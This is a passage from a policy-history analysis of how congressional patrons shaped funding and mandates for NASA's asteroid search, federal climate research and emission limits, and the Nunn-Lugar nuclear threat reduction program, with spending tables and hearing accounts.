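Brown died on July 15, 1999, after heart surgery. Morrison called him Congress's strongest supporter of the asteroid search. The committee continued to work on the subject after his death. In October 2002 the House passed Rohrabacher's bill to create awards for amateur astronomers who discover and track near-Earth asteroids (TerraDaily, 2002). The same week, his subcommittee held another hearing.

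Overlapping membership helps to explain the continuity. Five of the nine members who attended the 1998 hearing still sat on the subcommittee in 2002: Rohrabacher, Hall, Bart Gordon, Roscoe Bartlett and Dave Weldon. Gordon was by then its senior Democrat. The hearing record lists six staff, of whom only Richard Obermann held a Democratic post. The list does not show how many of them had worked with Brown, so it is weak evidence that his staff's knowledge survived. Some of the expertise lay outside Congress. Morrison, who testified in 2002, had presented the results of the detection workshop in 1993.

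The hearing also revealed a disagreement with NASA. The search for large objects was well advanced, and the subcommittee asked whether it should extend to smaller ones, which strike more often and could still destroy a city or a country. Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, thought it was too early to set a new goal. He also said that NASA should have no part in the expanded search if astronomers carried it out from the ground, because the agency existed mainly for missions in space. If that view had prevailed, NASA might have finished its catalog of large asteroids and left the smaller ones to others.

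Rohrabacher tried to prevent this by law. In June 2004 he introduced the George E. Brown Near-Earth Object Survey Act, but it did not get past his subcommittee. He introduced it again in March 2005 as H.R. 1022. The bill would require NASA to find and track objects at least 100 meters across, and would authorize $20 million for each of two years (House Committee on Science, *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act*, 2005). That was about five times the $4 million a year that AIAA (2004) reported for NASA's existing work. Gordon moved that the committee send the bill to the House, and the members agreed by voice vote.

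### How a mandate passed without money

Congress enacted the proposal in December 2005 as one section of a much larger NASA authorization act. The final text, reproduced in the US Code's *Near-Earth Objects* (2018), set the minimum size at 140 meters and the goal at finding 90% of such objects within 15 years. It also amended NASA's founding statute. The bill had proposed doing so by declaring the detection of near-Earth objects a proper use of the agency's expertise. The section omitted the proposed $20 million a year and named no other sum.

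Even the $20 million would only have been an authorization, and the science committee did not write NASA's appropriations, so a vote for the survey in 2005 did not oblige anyone to cut another NASA project. The law postponed the difficult question of funding by giving NASA a year to recommend a method and propose a budget for it.

NASA's report to Congress proposed only to continue the agency's existing work, which NASA conceded would not meet the goal. When the subcommittee held a hearing in November 2007, Democrats controlled the House again and Mark Udall of Colorado was chairman. He complained that NASA had not delivered a plan that would get the job done and promised to hold the agency to account. In its press release, the committee traced its interest in the subject back to Brown, who had died eight years earlier. Udall could question NASA as chairman, but he could not make the appropriators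 fund the work. Spending stayed below $4 million a year as late as 2009, according to The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022), a review of NASA's official history of the subject.

The deadline passed at the end of 2020. By the time of a House hearing in May 2025, almost 20 years after the law, astronomers had found only about 44% of the estimated number of objects 140 meters or larger.

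Money accounts for some of this delay, but smaller asteroids are also much harder to find. The light an asteroid reflects grows with the square of its diameter, so a 140-meter object reflects about 2% as much light as a one-kilometer object at the same distance and with an equally bright surface. Many small asteroids are also dark. Telescopes on the ground have a limited view, and some of these asteroids have orbits that make them easy to observe only once in several decades.

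NASA's answer is NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat instead of reflected sunlight, which makes dark ones easier to find. It began as NEOCam, a proposal that NASA passed over in a 2015 competition among science missions. NASA's planetary defense office later took charge of the project. An asteroid census had trouble competing as pure science, but it had a stronger case once NASA judged it by a legal duty to protect the public.

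In May 2025 the telescope's leader, Amy Mainzer, expected it to launch in late 2027, several months before NASA's formal commitment of June 2028. She told the subcommittee that it would allow NASA to reach 90% within 10 to 12 years of deployment, or between about 2037 and 2040. That is at least 17 years after the legal deadline. Without the telescope, NASA expects to need at least 30 years.

### What NASA spent

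Hearings, reports and position papers give spending figures for scattered years. The table lists these figures alongside the patrons' changes of position. Amounts in 2022 dollars are adjusted using the consumer price index. The second figure follows from Pilcher's statement that NASA had doubled the budget to $3 million.

| Year | Spending on the search | In 2022 dollars | Patrons | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
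| About 1995 | About $1 million | $1.9 million | Brown loses the chair in January 1995 | Shoemaker and colleagues |
| Before the doubling | About $1.5 million | $2.7 million | Brown in the minority | *Asteroids* |
| 1998 | $3 million | $5.4 million | Rohrabacher chairs the subcommittee | *Asteroids* |
| 2001 | $3.5 million | $5.8 million | Brown has died, in July 1999 | House Committee on Science |
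| 2002 | $3.5 million | $5.7 million | Rohrabacher chairs the subcommittee | House Committee on Science |
| 2004 | About $4 million | $6.2 million | Rohrabacher introduces his first survey bill | AIAA |
| 2009 | Under $4 million | Under $5.5 million | Rohrabacher in the minority since January 2007 | The Space Review |
| 2014 | $40 million | $49 million | Rohrabacher in the majority again | The Space Review |
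| 2022 | About $150 million, including missions | $150 million | Rohrabacher has left, in January 2019 | The Space Review |

The last figure is not strictly comparable with the others because it covers all of planetary defense, including spacecraft such as the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), which struck a small asteroid in September 2022 and changed its orbit.

### What moved the money

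Spending rose in the years after Brown lost his chair and held steady after he died. Allowing for inflation, NASA spent about as much in 2009 as in 1998. This goes against the prediction that funding falls within a few budgets of a patron leaving. But Rohrabacher was already in place when Brown died, so the case doesn't show what would have happened without a successor. The budget was also only $3 million, so there was little to cut.

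Brown and Rohrabacher probably deserve some credit for the early increase. NASA had a 90% goal because Brown's committee had asked for a survey, and Pilcher told Rohrabacher that the old budget was too small to meet it. The May 1998 hearing cannot have caused the doubling, though, because NASA had already doubled the budget by then. NASA was also under other pressure. In March 1998 astronomers mistakenly announced that a mile-wide asteroid had a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2028, which made headlines around the world, and two disaster films about impacts came out that summer. Even after the doubling, the committee and the press together had secured only about $2 million a year more than NASA was spending around 1995.

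Committee members wrote a new instruction within weeks of the 1994 comet impacts on Jupiter, but NASA was still spending about $1 million a year on asteroid surveys when Shoemaker's group wrote its plan. Landis and colleagues nonetheless credit the comet with giving significant impetus to the NASA program that began in 1998. The impacts may also have made astronomers' warnings easier to believe.

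The Space Review attributes the tenfold increase after 2009 to a different cause, a change in plans for human spaceflight. President Obama's administration ended Constellation, a program to return astronauts to the Moon, and proposed sending them to a near-Earth asteroid instead. NASA then needed to know which asteroids were within reach. The larger search budget lasted even though the mission never flew.

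In February 2013, a 20-meter asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, and the House science committee held hearings that spring. Courthouse News' *Congress Wrestles With Problems, Costs, of 'City Destroyer' Asteroids* reported that when a member asked what the country could do about a large asteroid heading for New York, NASA administrator Charles Bolden replied "Pray". At another hearing, the committee avoided promising public money. Rohrabacher, who had once sought $20 million a year for the search, congratulated the B612 Foundation, a private group hoping to build its own asteroid telescope, on "not using taxpayer dollars".

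The explosion may still have contributed to the 2014 budget, since the increase came sometime between 2009 and 2014. Its influence on NASA's organization is clearer. *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, 2022) connects it with the agency's decision to take formal responsibility for planetary defense in 2016. Judging by the budget figures, though, a president's wish to send astronauts somewhere new did more for the search than either impact or either legislator.

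This ranking of causes can reasonably be challenged, because without Brown and Rohrabacher, NASA might have had no search for the Obama administration to expand. Weiler's testimony shows that the agency was willing to give up part of the work in 2002, and the 2005 law made that much harder. The law brought in almost no money at first, but it later gave supporters of NEO Surveyor their best argument for protecting a much larger budget. When NASA's budget proposal for 2023 cut the telescope's funding sharply and delayed its launch by at least two years, scientists defended it as essential to meeting the 2005 goal. Draft spending bills in both chambers restored some of the money, about three years after Rohrabacher had left Congress.

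### The four outcomes

The search is still running. Fox, NASA's head of science, testified in May 2025 that NASA-funded telescopes had made 96% of all discoveries of near-Earth objects. By then, astronomers had cataloged about 38,000 of these objects, of all sizes.

Funding was flat in real terms for the decade after Brown's death. In 2022, three years after Rohrabacher left, it was about three times its 2014 level, although much of the increase paid for spacecraft. Funding was not secure in May 2025, when the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47%. Fox could not yet say how that would affect planetary defense.

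After Brown died, the mandate expanded from large asteroids to include those as small as 140 meters, and it became law rather than a request from one committee. In 2017 Congress also required annual progress reports to committees in both chambers, and it reaffirmed the survey in 2022, when neither Brown nor Rohrabacher was in office. NASA is still required to complete the survey but missed its deadline by a wide margin.

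Congress held hearings on asteroids fairly regularly, in 1993, 1998, 2002 and 2007 under three different chairs, and held more in 2013. The hearing of May 2025 came a few months after astronomers briefly gave a newly found asteroid, 2024 YR4, a better than 1% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Mike Haridopolos, a Florida Republican, chaired it, and members of both parties praised the program. According to its charter, the House Science Committee's *From Detection to Deflection* (2025), one purpose was to check NASA's progress under the law named after Brown.

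## Climate hearings in the 1980s and what followed when their sponsors left

George Brown, the first patron of the asteroid search, also introduced the bill behind the first federal law on climate research. Climate change attracted many more champions in Congress than asteroids did, from both parties. During the 1980s they helped protect federal research on the greenhouse effect. Several also wanted a general limit on greenhouse gas emissions, which Congress never passed. By January 1995 the best-known sponsors had left Congress or lost their chairs. By then a statute and several agencies supported the research program, but not the proposed emission limits.

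### A weak law in 1978

The National Climate Program Act originated with the staff of the president's Domestic Council, not with Brown. The American Institute of Physics' *Government* (2026), a history of federal climate policy, traces it to a bill they drafted in 1974 to expand research, after droughts and high food prices had alarmed officials. A congressional committee held the first hearings devoted to climate change in May 1976, and Brown led more in 1977. *Climate Change and the Farm Bill* (Coppess, 2022) dates Brown's own bill, H.R. 6669, to April 27, 1977, when it had 24 cosponsors. President Carter signed the act in 1978.

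The act created a National Climate Program Office inside the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Members of both parties had insisted on practical services for states and farmers, but the office received only a few million dollars a year and had no control over what other agencies requested. The Department of Energy, which the act had not chosen as the lead agency, won larger increases for carbon dioxide research than the new office did. The growth in research money stopped in 1980, when Congress was trying to balance the budget.

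Interest in new legislation had already collapsed. The American Institute of Physics, citing a 1999 count, reports six climate bills in each of 1977 and 1978, none in 1979 and at most one a year until the late 1980s. Brown, who sponsored the 1978 act, stayed in the House throughout this period. He evidently did not think the act had solved the problem, since in 1989 he called federal climate research "a bureaucratic nightmare".

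### A lobbyist and a geophysicist

Much of the work that led to the hearings took place outside Congress. In the late 1970s Rafe Pomerance, a lobbyist for the environmental group Friends of the Earth, read in a government publication that burning fossil fuels might seriously damage the atmosphere within decades. According to the Pulitzer Center's *"Losing Earth" Full Text Summary*, which condenses a history by the journalist Nathaniel Rich, he was surprised that he had never heard of the problem. He sought out Gordon MacDonald, a geophysicist who had worked on a climate study for JASON, a group of scientists who usually advised the government on military matters.

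The two men briefed officials across Washington until they reached Frank Press, Carter's science adviser. Press asked the National Academy of Sciences whether the computer models behind the warnings were reliable. In 1979 a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney concluded that they were, and that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C.

The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs held a symposium on carbon dioxide on July 30, 1979, the same month that Charney's panel met. It also covered synthetic fuels made from coal, which would release more carbon dioxide than oil. The Carter administration wanted to subsidize these fuels after two oil crises. The Senate energy committee followed with a hearing on April 3, 1980, where Paul Tsongas, a Massachusetts Democrat, condemned the government's energy policy as a "disastrous example of short-term planning".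 His remarks don't establish that he called the hearing.

Neither event changed energy policy. Congress ordered another study from the Academy through the Energy Security Act of 1980, but the resulting report did little to help the sponsors. Published in 1983, it found "reason for concern, but not panic" and mainly recommended more research.

### How two subcommittees resisted a budget cut

President Reagan took office in January 1981, and his administration planned to cut carbon dioxide research, which it considered unnecessary. Two Democrats on the House science committee were in a position to object. James Scheuer of New York chaired its subcommittee on environmental research, and Al Gore of Tennessee chaired the one on investigations. At Harvard, Gore had attended lectures by the oceanographer Roger Revelle, who showed students how quickly carbon dioxide was accumulating. Gore's subcommittee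 had only five members and did not write the Energy Department's budget, but it could make officials defend that budget in public.

The two subcommittees held joint hearings on July 31, 1981, and March 25, 1982. At the second, recorded in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (House Committee on Science and Technology, 1982), Gore said that the administration was making drastic cuts despite commitments it had given the subcommittees the previous July. Scheuer put the request for research at $17 million and the administration's figure at $4 million.

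The order of witnesses added to the pressure. Melvin Calvin, a prominent chemist, testified first. James Hansen of NASA and George Kukla of the Lamont-Doherty Geological Observatory followed with evidence on shrinking Antarctic ice and rising seas. Two Energy Department officials came last and had to defend the cut. The record lists three staff members as present (science consultant James Greene, technical consultant Maryanne Bach and minority lawyer David Clement) but does not show which of them found the witnesses. According to the Pulitzer Center's summary of Rich's history, Gore deliberately cast Hansen as the hero and Frederick Koomanoff, who ran the department's carbon dioxide program, as the villain.

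Hansen also had a personal stake in the outcome. After the *New York Times* reported one of his studies on its front page in August 1981, the Energy Department withdrew money it had promised him, and he had to lay off five people.

Robert Walker, a Pennsylvania Republican, accepted that carbon dioxide was increasing but objected that he had heard much the same testimony in each of his five years on the committee. He wondered how often Congress had to confirm a problem before it acted, and said that scientists who depended on federal money always recommended more research. Gore answered that the remedies would be so sweeping that politicians would need more certainty before attempting them.

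This debate was more complicated than the Pulitzer Center's description of it, in which Republicans wanted action and Democrats wanted more studies. Walker proposed no limit on emissions, and one alternative he suggested was to switch from research to monitoring, which would have supported a smaller budget. When Scheuer asked why Republicans did not press for remedies against acid rain, Walker replied that acid rain needed more research.

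The American Institute of Physics credits the hearings and the press attention they attracted with preventing the worst of the cuts, although some important research ended abruptly. An aide involved in the effort said that members of Congress paid attention to science mainly when the press did. But the administration also softened its position on many environmental issues after its first two years, as its most hostile appointees left. Gore and Scheuer therefore probably saved part of the program for a budget or two, but may deserve less credit for its survival after that. By one estimate from the time, the government was still spending less than $50 million a year on research directly about global warming.

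### Chafee's hearings and the summer of 1988

The next important sponsor was John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican who chaired the Senate subcommittee on environmental pollution. On June 10 and 11, 1986, he held hearings on the greenhouse effect and the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. Scientists had recently discovered severe ozone loss over Antarctica, and the news had frightened the public.

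The Pulitzer Center reports that Pomerance, who had moved to the World Resources Institute, persuaded Chafee to combine the two subjects, although he worried that people would confuse them. *Climate Change* (Whitehouse, 2016), a Senate speech by a later Rhode Island senator, reprints a *Washington Post* article that quotes Pomerance calling these "the breakthrough hearings" and says he helped to suggest witnesses. He was speaking thirty years later about an event he had helped to arrange, but the *Post* did report the hearings on its front page.

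Hansen testified for Chafee, and later said his statement was very similar to the one that made him famous in 1988. He also testified to the Senate energy committee in November 1987, but as a private citizen, because the White House budget office had demanded changes to his text. No senator asked him why he was appearing as a private citizen. New scientific findings alone cannot explain why the June 23, 1988, hearing attracted so much more attention.

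Tim Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, presided over that hearing, but he depended on the energy committee's chairman, J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, who had the power to call it. Johnston opened the session and then handed it to Wirth.

David Harwood, an aide to Wirth, told the environmental news site Grist that the staff had tried to work out when Washington would be really hot. That may explain why the hearing was held in summer, but not why it fell on that exact day, since no office could have known weeks ahead that the temperature would reach 101°F or that a severe drought would stop barges on the Mississippi. Grist, writing twenty years later, also gives the date as June 28.

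In *1988*, a draft chapter of his memoirs, Hansen (2021) writes that he telephoned Pomerance the day before the hearing to make sure reporters would come, because he intended to make "a pretty strong statement". Wirth read his testimony shortly before the session and moved him to the front of the list so that he would speak when people were most attentive. Hansen told the senators he was 99% confident that the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation, and that there was a very strong case that the greenhouse effect was causing it. Afterwards he told reporters it was time to "stop waffling".

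Hansen complains that most reports, including those on television, wrongly described him as blaming the drought on the greenhouse effect, although the witnesses had agreed that nobody could attribute any individual drought to it. He also regrets a remark his model could not support, about regional weather patterns.

### Measuring the effect of the hearings

The *New York Times* put Hansen's testimony on its front page under the headline "Global Warming Has Begun, Expert Tells Senate". Surveys in the following months found that 68% of respondents had heard of the greenhouse effect, up from 38% in 1981. The seven years between those figures also included the ozone scare, Chafee's hearings and the drought, so the June 1988 hearing can explain only part of the increase.

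Grist and the Pulitzer Center both report that members of Congress had introduced 32 climate bills by the end of 1988. The count for 1978 was six, although the two years' counts may be based on different definitions of a climate bill. The number of hearings and other congressional actions on climate peaked in 1989.

Some of this activity began before Wirth's hearing. Members introduced several climate bills in 1987, four of which mentioned global warming. In March 1988, 42 senators from both parties asked Reagan to seek a treaty on carbon emissions. Kingdon's theory of policy windows fits these events fairly well. The sponsors had witnesses and proposals ready when the hot summer got their colleagues' attention, and they had created some of the earlier interest themselves.

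None of the 32 bills became law. While running for president in August 1988, George H. W. Bush promised to use the "White House effect" against the greenhouse effect, but his chief of staff, John Sununu, later opposed any agreement that might require limits on emissions.

Gore, a senator since 1985, tried to weaken this opposition with another hearing on May 8, 1989. The White House budget office had inserted language into Hansen's testimony that cast doubt on his conclusions. Hansen recalls that he sent Gore a note about the changes on the Friday evening before the hearing, and that Gore soon asked whether he would speak to the *New York Times* over the weekend. The story ran on the front page on the morning of the hearing. Hansen had wanted to explain that warming would also bring heavier rain and stronger storms, and he was disappointed that reporters cared only about the censorship.

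The publicity embarrassed the White House, and Sununu signed a statement supporting an international workshop and a proposal for a treaty. In November, however, the United States and three other governments blocked a plan for industrial countries to freeze emissions at 1990 levels by 2000. As in 1982, Gore had confronted officials with scientists and invited the press, and he had again won a concession in words, but these methods could not produce a policy that the president's closest adviser opposed.

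### The research program gets a statute

Research was easier for everyone to accept. Then-Senator Joe Biden introduced a bill in 1987 calling for a national climate program, and in 1989 a committee of federal agencies wrote a detailed research plan, which President Bush approved. Congress gave the plan a legal basis in the Global Change Research Act of 1990, which created the United States Global Change Research Program to coordinate the agencies' work and required a national assessment of the effects of climate change.

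The act came partly from the alarm of 1988, but its design owed much to officials who had spent months bargaining over each agency's share. It also served opponents of emission limits, so research had supporters on both sides of the emissions debate. One observer quoted by the American Institute of Physics said that stressing scientific uncertainty suited both scientists and politicians, because it justified more money for research while delaying decisions about policy.

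The same Congress wrote climate change into farm policy. Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat who chaired the Senate agriculture committee, introduced a bill in September 1989 with 14 cosponsors from both parties. It proposed a climate office in the Department of Agriculture, new research, and tree planting on at least an eighth of the land in a federal conservation program. The Senate passed an amended version by unanimous consent that November, but the House did not take it up. Leahy's committee then put the text into the Senate's farm bill. The final negotiators kept the office but cut most of the research, and this reduced version became a separate title of the 1990 law. Coppess found that no farm bill in the following three decades had a climate title, although Leahy stayed in the Senate throughout.

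### The sponsors leave

Gore and Wirth had both left the Senate by January 1993, Gore to become vice president. Brown lost the chair of the science committee in January 1995, when Republicans took control of the House. Walker, who had asked in 1982 how much more research the country needed, succeeded him.

Spending on climate research had risen steeply by then. The table gives figures reported by the American Institute of Physics, some of which come from the Government Accountability Office, adjusted for inflation with the consumer price index.

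| Year | Federal climate research | In 2017 dollars | Patrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Under $20 million | Under $100 million | No climate hearings yet |
| Mid-1980s | Under $50 million, for global warming only | Under $115 million | Gore in the Senate, Brown and Scheuer in the House |
| 1991 | Over $1 billion | Over $1.8 billion | Gore and Wirth in the Senate, Brown becomes chairman |
| 1993 | $1.3 billion | $2.2 billion | Gore becomes vice president, Wirth leaves the Senate |
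| 1995 | $1.8 billion | $2.9 billion | Brown loses the chair |
| 2015 | About $2.5 billion | $2.6 billion | None of the three in office |
| 2017 | $2.8 billion | $2.8 billion | None of the three in office |

The figures for 1993 and 2017 come from the Government Accountability Office and cover climate science, while those for 1991, 1995 and 2015 are budgets of the Global Change Research Program. The jump between the mid-1980s and 1991 is misleading because much of the new program's budget was relabeled existing money. More than half of the budget went to NASA's Mission to Planet Earth, which had many purposes besides climate research.

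Research spending stayed at roughly the same level for two decades after the sponsors left. The program's budget was about a tenth lower in 2015 than in 1995 after inflation, though the American Institute of Physics describes it as slightly higher. The Government Accountability Office's figures show a rise of 28% between 1993 and 2017.

The new majority still did some damage. Congress cut NASA's overall budget year after year in the 1990s, and the agency got much weaker satellite observations than it had planned. Rohrabacher, who supported the asteroid search, used hearings to dispute climate science. These changes followed the 1994 election, as the theory of coalition drift predicts, and are harder to connect with the departures of Gore and Wirth two years earlier.

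### Why emission limits stalled

Proposals for emission limits were already failing while all their sponsors were still in Congress, so the loss of those sponsors from about 1993 cannot have caused the failure. The bills of 1988 died, and Sununu had turned the White House against limits by the end of 1989. Around 1990, Republicans also began inviting to the hearings scientists who denied that warming was a serious problem, mostly the same half dozen each year.

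In October 1992, the Senate ratified the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty meant to keep greenhouse gases from reaching dangerous levels, but Congress passed no major law to carry it out in the decades that followed.

Gore's move to the executive branch is a useful test because he gained power by leaving the Senate. As vice president, he helped persuade President Clinton to adopt a target for emissions. The administration then proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels. The House narrowly passed it, but it died in the Senate after industries won one exemption after another. In 1997, senators voted 95 to 0 to reject any treaty that did not set limits for developing countries. Gore helped rescue the negotiations in Kyoto that year, but the administration never submitted the resulting agreement to the Senate. Chafee also gained power, chairing the Senate environment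 committee from 1995 until his death in 1999, but Congress passed no limit on emissions in those years either.

Wirth himself blames organized industry. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Climate Change, Part I* (2019), he recalled that the largest Senate climate bill of 1990 had 12 Democratic and eight Republican sponsors. In his account, the quick passage of an ozone treaty and stricter air pollution rules then frightened manufacturers, who formed the Global Climate Coalition to prevent a third defeat. His dates are imprecise. He said the coalition lasted about 15 years from the early 1990s, but the American Institute of Physics reports that it collapsed in 2000. He also placed the end of cooperation between the parties about a decade after Sununu's resistance. His explanation still agrees with the other evidence on the coalition's advertising and lobbying.

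New sponsors also kept appearing, which suggests that a shortage of champions was not the problem. In 2003, John McCain, a Republican, and Joseph Lieberman, a Democrat, secured a Senate vote on a bill to create a market in emission permits, which failed by 55 votes to 43. In 2009, the House narrowly passed a larger trading scheme sponsored by Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, but the threat of a filibuster stopped it in the Senate. Over five years around that time, companies that relied on fossil fuels spent roughly a billion dollars lobbying Congress on climate change, about ten times as much as environmental groups and their allies.

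Party realignment and industry opposition therefore explain the stall better than the departures of 1993 and 1995, though they worked partly by removing champions. McCain withdrew his support for climate legislation when he faced a primary challenge from the right. Well-funded groups helped defeat other Republicans who favored regulation, and most of the members who replaced them in 2010 rejected the subject entirely. Losing one sponsor had made little difference as long as others could take over, but after 2010 a Republican who wanted to do so risked losing their seat.

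For the same reason, the difference in how research and emission limits fared isn't enough to show how much a statute protects a program. Research threatened no industry and employed scientists in several agencies, so it would probably have been easier to defend even without the 1990 act. Limits imposed large costs on organized companies, and Wilson expected the strongest resistance in such cases.

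The Clean Air Act provides better evidence on this point. Congress passed it in 1970, mainly to deal with smog. Environmental groups later sued under it, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to regulate greenhouse gases if it found them dangerous. The EPA made that finding in 2009 and issued rules for cars and, later, new power plants. The Court eventually struck down the EPA's plan for existing power plants because Congress had not clearly authorized it. Even so, an old statute with an agency to enforce it produced federal limits on greenhouse gases after two decades of new bills had failed.

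Congress did ban one group of potent greenhouse gases, the hydrofluorocarbons used in refrigerators, in a bipartisan energy bill that became part of a pandemic stimulus law in December 2020. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, a much larger climate law, relied on tax credits and subsidies and omitted the carbon taxes and penalties that earlier sponsors had wanted. It passed the Senate by the smallest possible margin, with every Republican opposed.

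### The four outcomes

The research program continued for decades after its sponsors left. President George W. Bush renamed and narrowed it, and President Obama restored the old name. It is much weaker in 2026. According to the American Institute of Physics, the second Trump administration has cancelled federal climate work on a large scale since January 2025, sometimes illegally, and has driven many scientists out of their jobs. The program still exists only to the extent that agencies have managed to continue its work.

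Federal funding for climate research was roughly stable in real terms from the mid-1990s to 2017. Trump's first administration proposed eliminating it, but Congress restored the money. In 2025 that was no longer enough, because officials stopped projects that Congress had already funded.

The 1990 mandate remained broad, but presidents did not always respect it. George W. Bush's appointees suppressed the first national assessment, published in 2000, and forbade government scientists to refer to it. In 2018, scientists published the fourth assessment, which bluntly warned of future damage, despite objections from Trump's appointees. Limits on carbon dioxide had no mandate beyond the Clean Air Act, and in 2025 the Trump administration openly stopped enforcing them.

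Hearings continued after their peak in 1989, but their purpose changed, which a simple count would not show. James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, repeatedly held Senate hearings in the 2000s to present global warming as a hoax. In April 2019, with Democrats again in control of the House, Wirth returned as a witness at a hearing on why Congress had failed to act.

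## Nunn, Lugar and the funding of nuclear threat reduction

Congress created the Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) program in 1991 to secure and dismantle the weapons of the former Soviet Union. Its patrons from the start were Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican and an expert on foreign affairs. The program began with $400 million, several hundred times what NASA was spending on its asteroid search. Unlike limits on greenhouse gases, it imposed no costs on American industry. Nunn left the Senate in January 1997 and Lugar in January 2013, so the program's budgets can be compared across the periods when it had both patrons, only Lugar, and neither.

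### Two chairmen withdraw their bill

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev and held him under house arrest for three days. The coup failed, but it raised the question of who would control the country's nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union broke up. It had about 27,000 of them, according to *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan 2014), the official history of the program.

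Shortly after the coup, Nunn attended a conference in Budapest, where another participant invited him to Moscow to meet Gorbachev. According to *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013), a review of the evidence on the law's origins, Nunn came away convinced that the United States had to help keep Soviet weapons and nuclear materials under central control. Les Aspin, a Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, had a separate plan for $1 billion in humanitarian aid.

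That autumn, the two chairmen combined their proposals while negotiating the final text of the annual defense authorization, and included them in the bill. The package would have paid for humanitarian aid and for help in moving, storing and dismantling weapons. It would also have paid to convert arms factories to civilian work, clean up military bases, and house former officers of the Soviet rocket forces.

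Nunn and Aspin chaired the responsible committees in both chambers, and their party held both majorities. As chairmen they had power over the text, but they had to withdraw the proposal because their colleagues were afraid to vote for it. The White House gave it little support, polls showed that Americans opposed direct aid to the Soviet Union, and many members saw the plan as charity for an old enemy. Some senators told Nunn that they could not defend it to voters in a one-minute sound bite.

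### The breakfast of November 21

Nunn then turned to his friend Lugar. Both already belonged to a five-member steering committee on preventing the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The other members were David Hamburg, president of the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the philanthropic foundation that supported the committee; William Perry, a Stanford professor; and John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution.

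Ashton Carter, a physicist who directed a center for security studies at Harvard, had meanwhile led a study called *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, with money from Carnegie and the MacArthur Foundation. It described where the Soviet weapons were and what might happen to them if the state disintegrated. Hamburg arranged for Carter to brief Nunn and Lugar in Lugar's office. Carter then worked with staff from both senators' offices, including Nunn's aide Richard Combs, to turn the study into a draft bill within days.

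On November 21 Nunn and Lugar invited a larger group of senators to breakfast, where Carter presented his findings. Four days later the Senate debated their proposal as an amendment to a bill on a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (Woolf, 2012), a Congressional Research Service report, summarizes the debate. Senator Joe Biden said the United States would be "assisting ourselves" by paying to dismantle Soviet weapons. Opponents called the money foreign aid and warned that it would free Soviet funds for new weapons. The Senate passed the legislation 86 to 8, the House accepted the amendment in the final negotiated text, and President George H. W. Bush signed the bill on December 12.

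The Nunn-Lugar Act, officially the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991, allowed the Defense Department to take up to $400 million from its other accounts to help the Soviet Union and its successor states destroy weapons, store and transport them safely, and prevent their spread. The law was easier to pass because it added no new money to the budget, but drawing on existing accounts also gave the Pentagon a reason to resent the program.

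### What had changed in a few weeks

Soskis compares the failed Nunn-Aspin proposal to the control in a scientific experiment, because Congress rejected it and soon passed another version with many of the same provisions. The control is imperfect because the second version had a Republican sponsor and focused on weapons, so its supporters could describe it as defense spending. Carter had also briefed the senators, and several who had opposed the first proposal supported the second. Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen a bill's fate turn around so fast.

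Four Soviet researchers, some from inside the government, traveled to Washington to ask for help storing and dismantling weapons. In a 2010 dissertation that Soskis summarizes, Sara Kutchesfahani concluded that Soviet visitors did more than anyone else to convince the key senators that the situation was urgent. The senators then used the Harvard research to persuade their colleagues.

Ranking these four causes is harder than ruling out others. The White House did little for either version, so a change in the president's position cannot explain the result. Public opinion probably did not reverse in a few weeks either. The change was mainly among senators, who had received better information and a proposal they could defend to their constituents.

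### Nine years of preparation

Carnegie's involvement began long before the coup. Hamburg, a psychiatrist who had headed the Institute of Medicine, took over the foundation in 1982. With Jane Wales, an arms control expert, he started a program called Avoiding Nuclear War. It paid for university research groups and for meetings of American and Soviet scholars, held once a year in each country. Hamburg also introduced the scholars to members of Congress from both parties. By 1991 the people who would write, promote and carry out the Nunn-Lugar Act already knew one another, and they knew several Soviet scientists with access to Gorbachev.

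In Kingdon's terms, the foundation had kept the policy stream supplied with specialists and ideas until a window opened. How much the law depended on this is less clear. Soskis believes that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the foundations, because he cared intensely about the subject and his staff understood it, but almost certainly not as fast. Soskis leaves open how much of the Harvard report went into the law. He relied largely on foundation reports and the recollections of participants, many of whom had reason to think well of the foundations' work.

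Soskis suggests that the time saved may have decided whether some nuclear material was secure. Woolf's account of the first years gives some reason to doubt this. The Defense Department spent little of the $400 million in the first fiscal year, and Congress had to extend the department's authority to use the rest. Before the United States could spend money in a recipient country, it had to negotiate an "umbrella agreement" with that country, covering matters such as customs and the legal status of American workers. Agencies in Washington also had to agree on who would do what. Some of that delay would have happened even if the law had passed six months later, although American officials would have had less to offer when the negotiations began.

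The nine years of preparation probably helped more by training people than by saving time. A determined senator with a capable staff could have written a $400 million amendment, but he could not quickly have produced a dozen experts who knew the Soviet arsenal, trusted one another and were ready to take government jobs.

### From the Senate and Harvard to the Pentagon

Many of those experts took such jobs after President Clinton took office in January 1993. Aspin became secretary of defense, and Perry succeeded him a year later. Carter became the assistant secretary responsible for the program. He later presented an award named after Nunn and Lugar to three women whose work on the program is described in a Defense Department article. Gloria Duffy coordinated the program and led negotiations with Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Susan Koch, who had also worked at the Arms Control and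 Disarmament Agency, coordinated it with American arms control policy. Laura Holgate had been Carter's assistant at Harvard and later became the deputy assistant secretary in charge of threat reduction.

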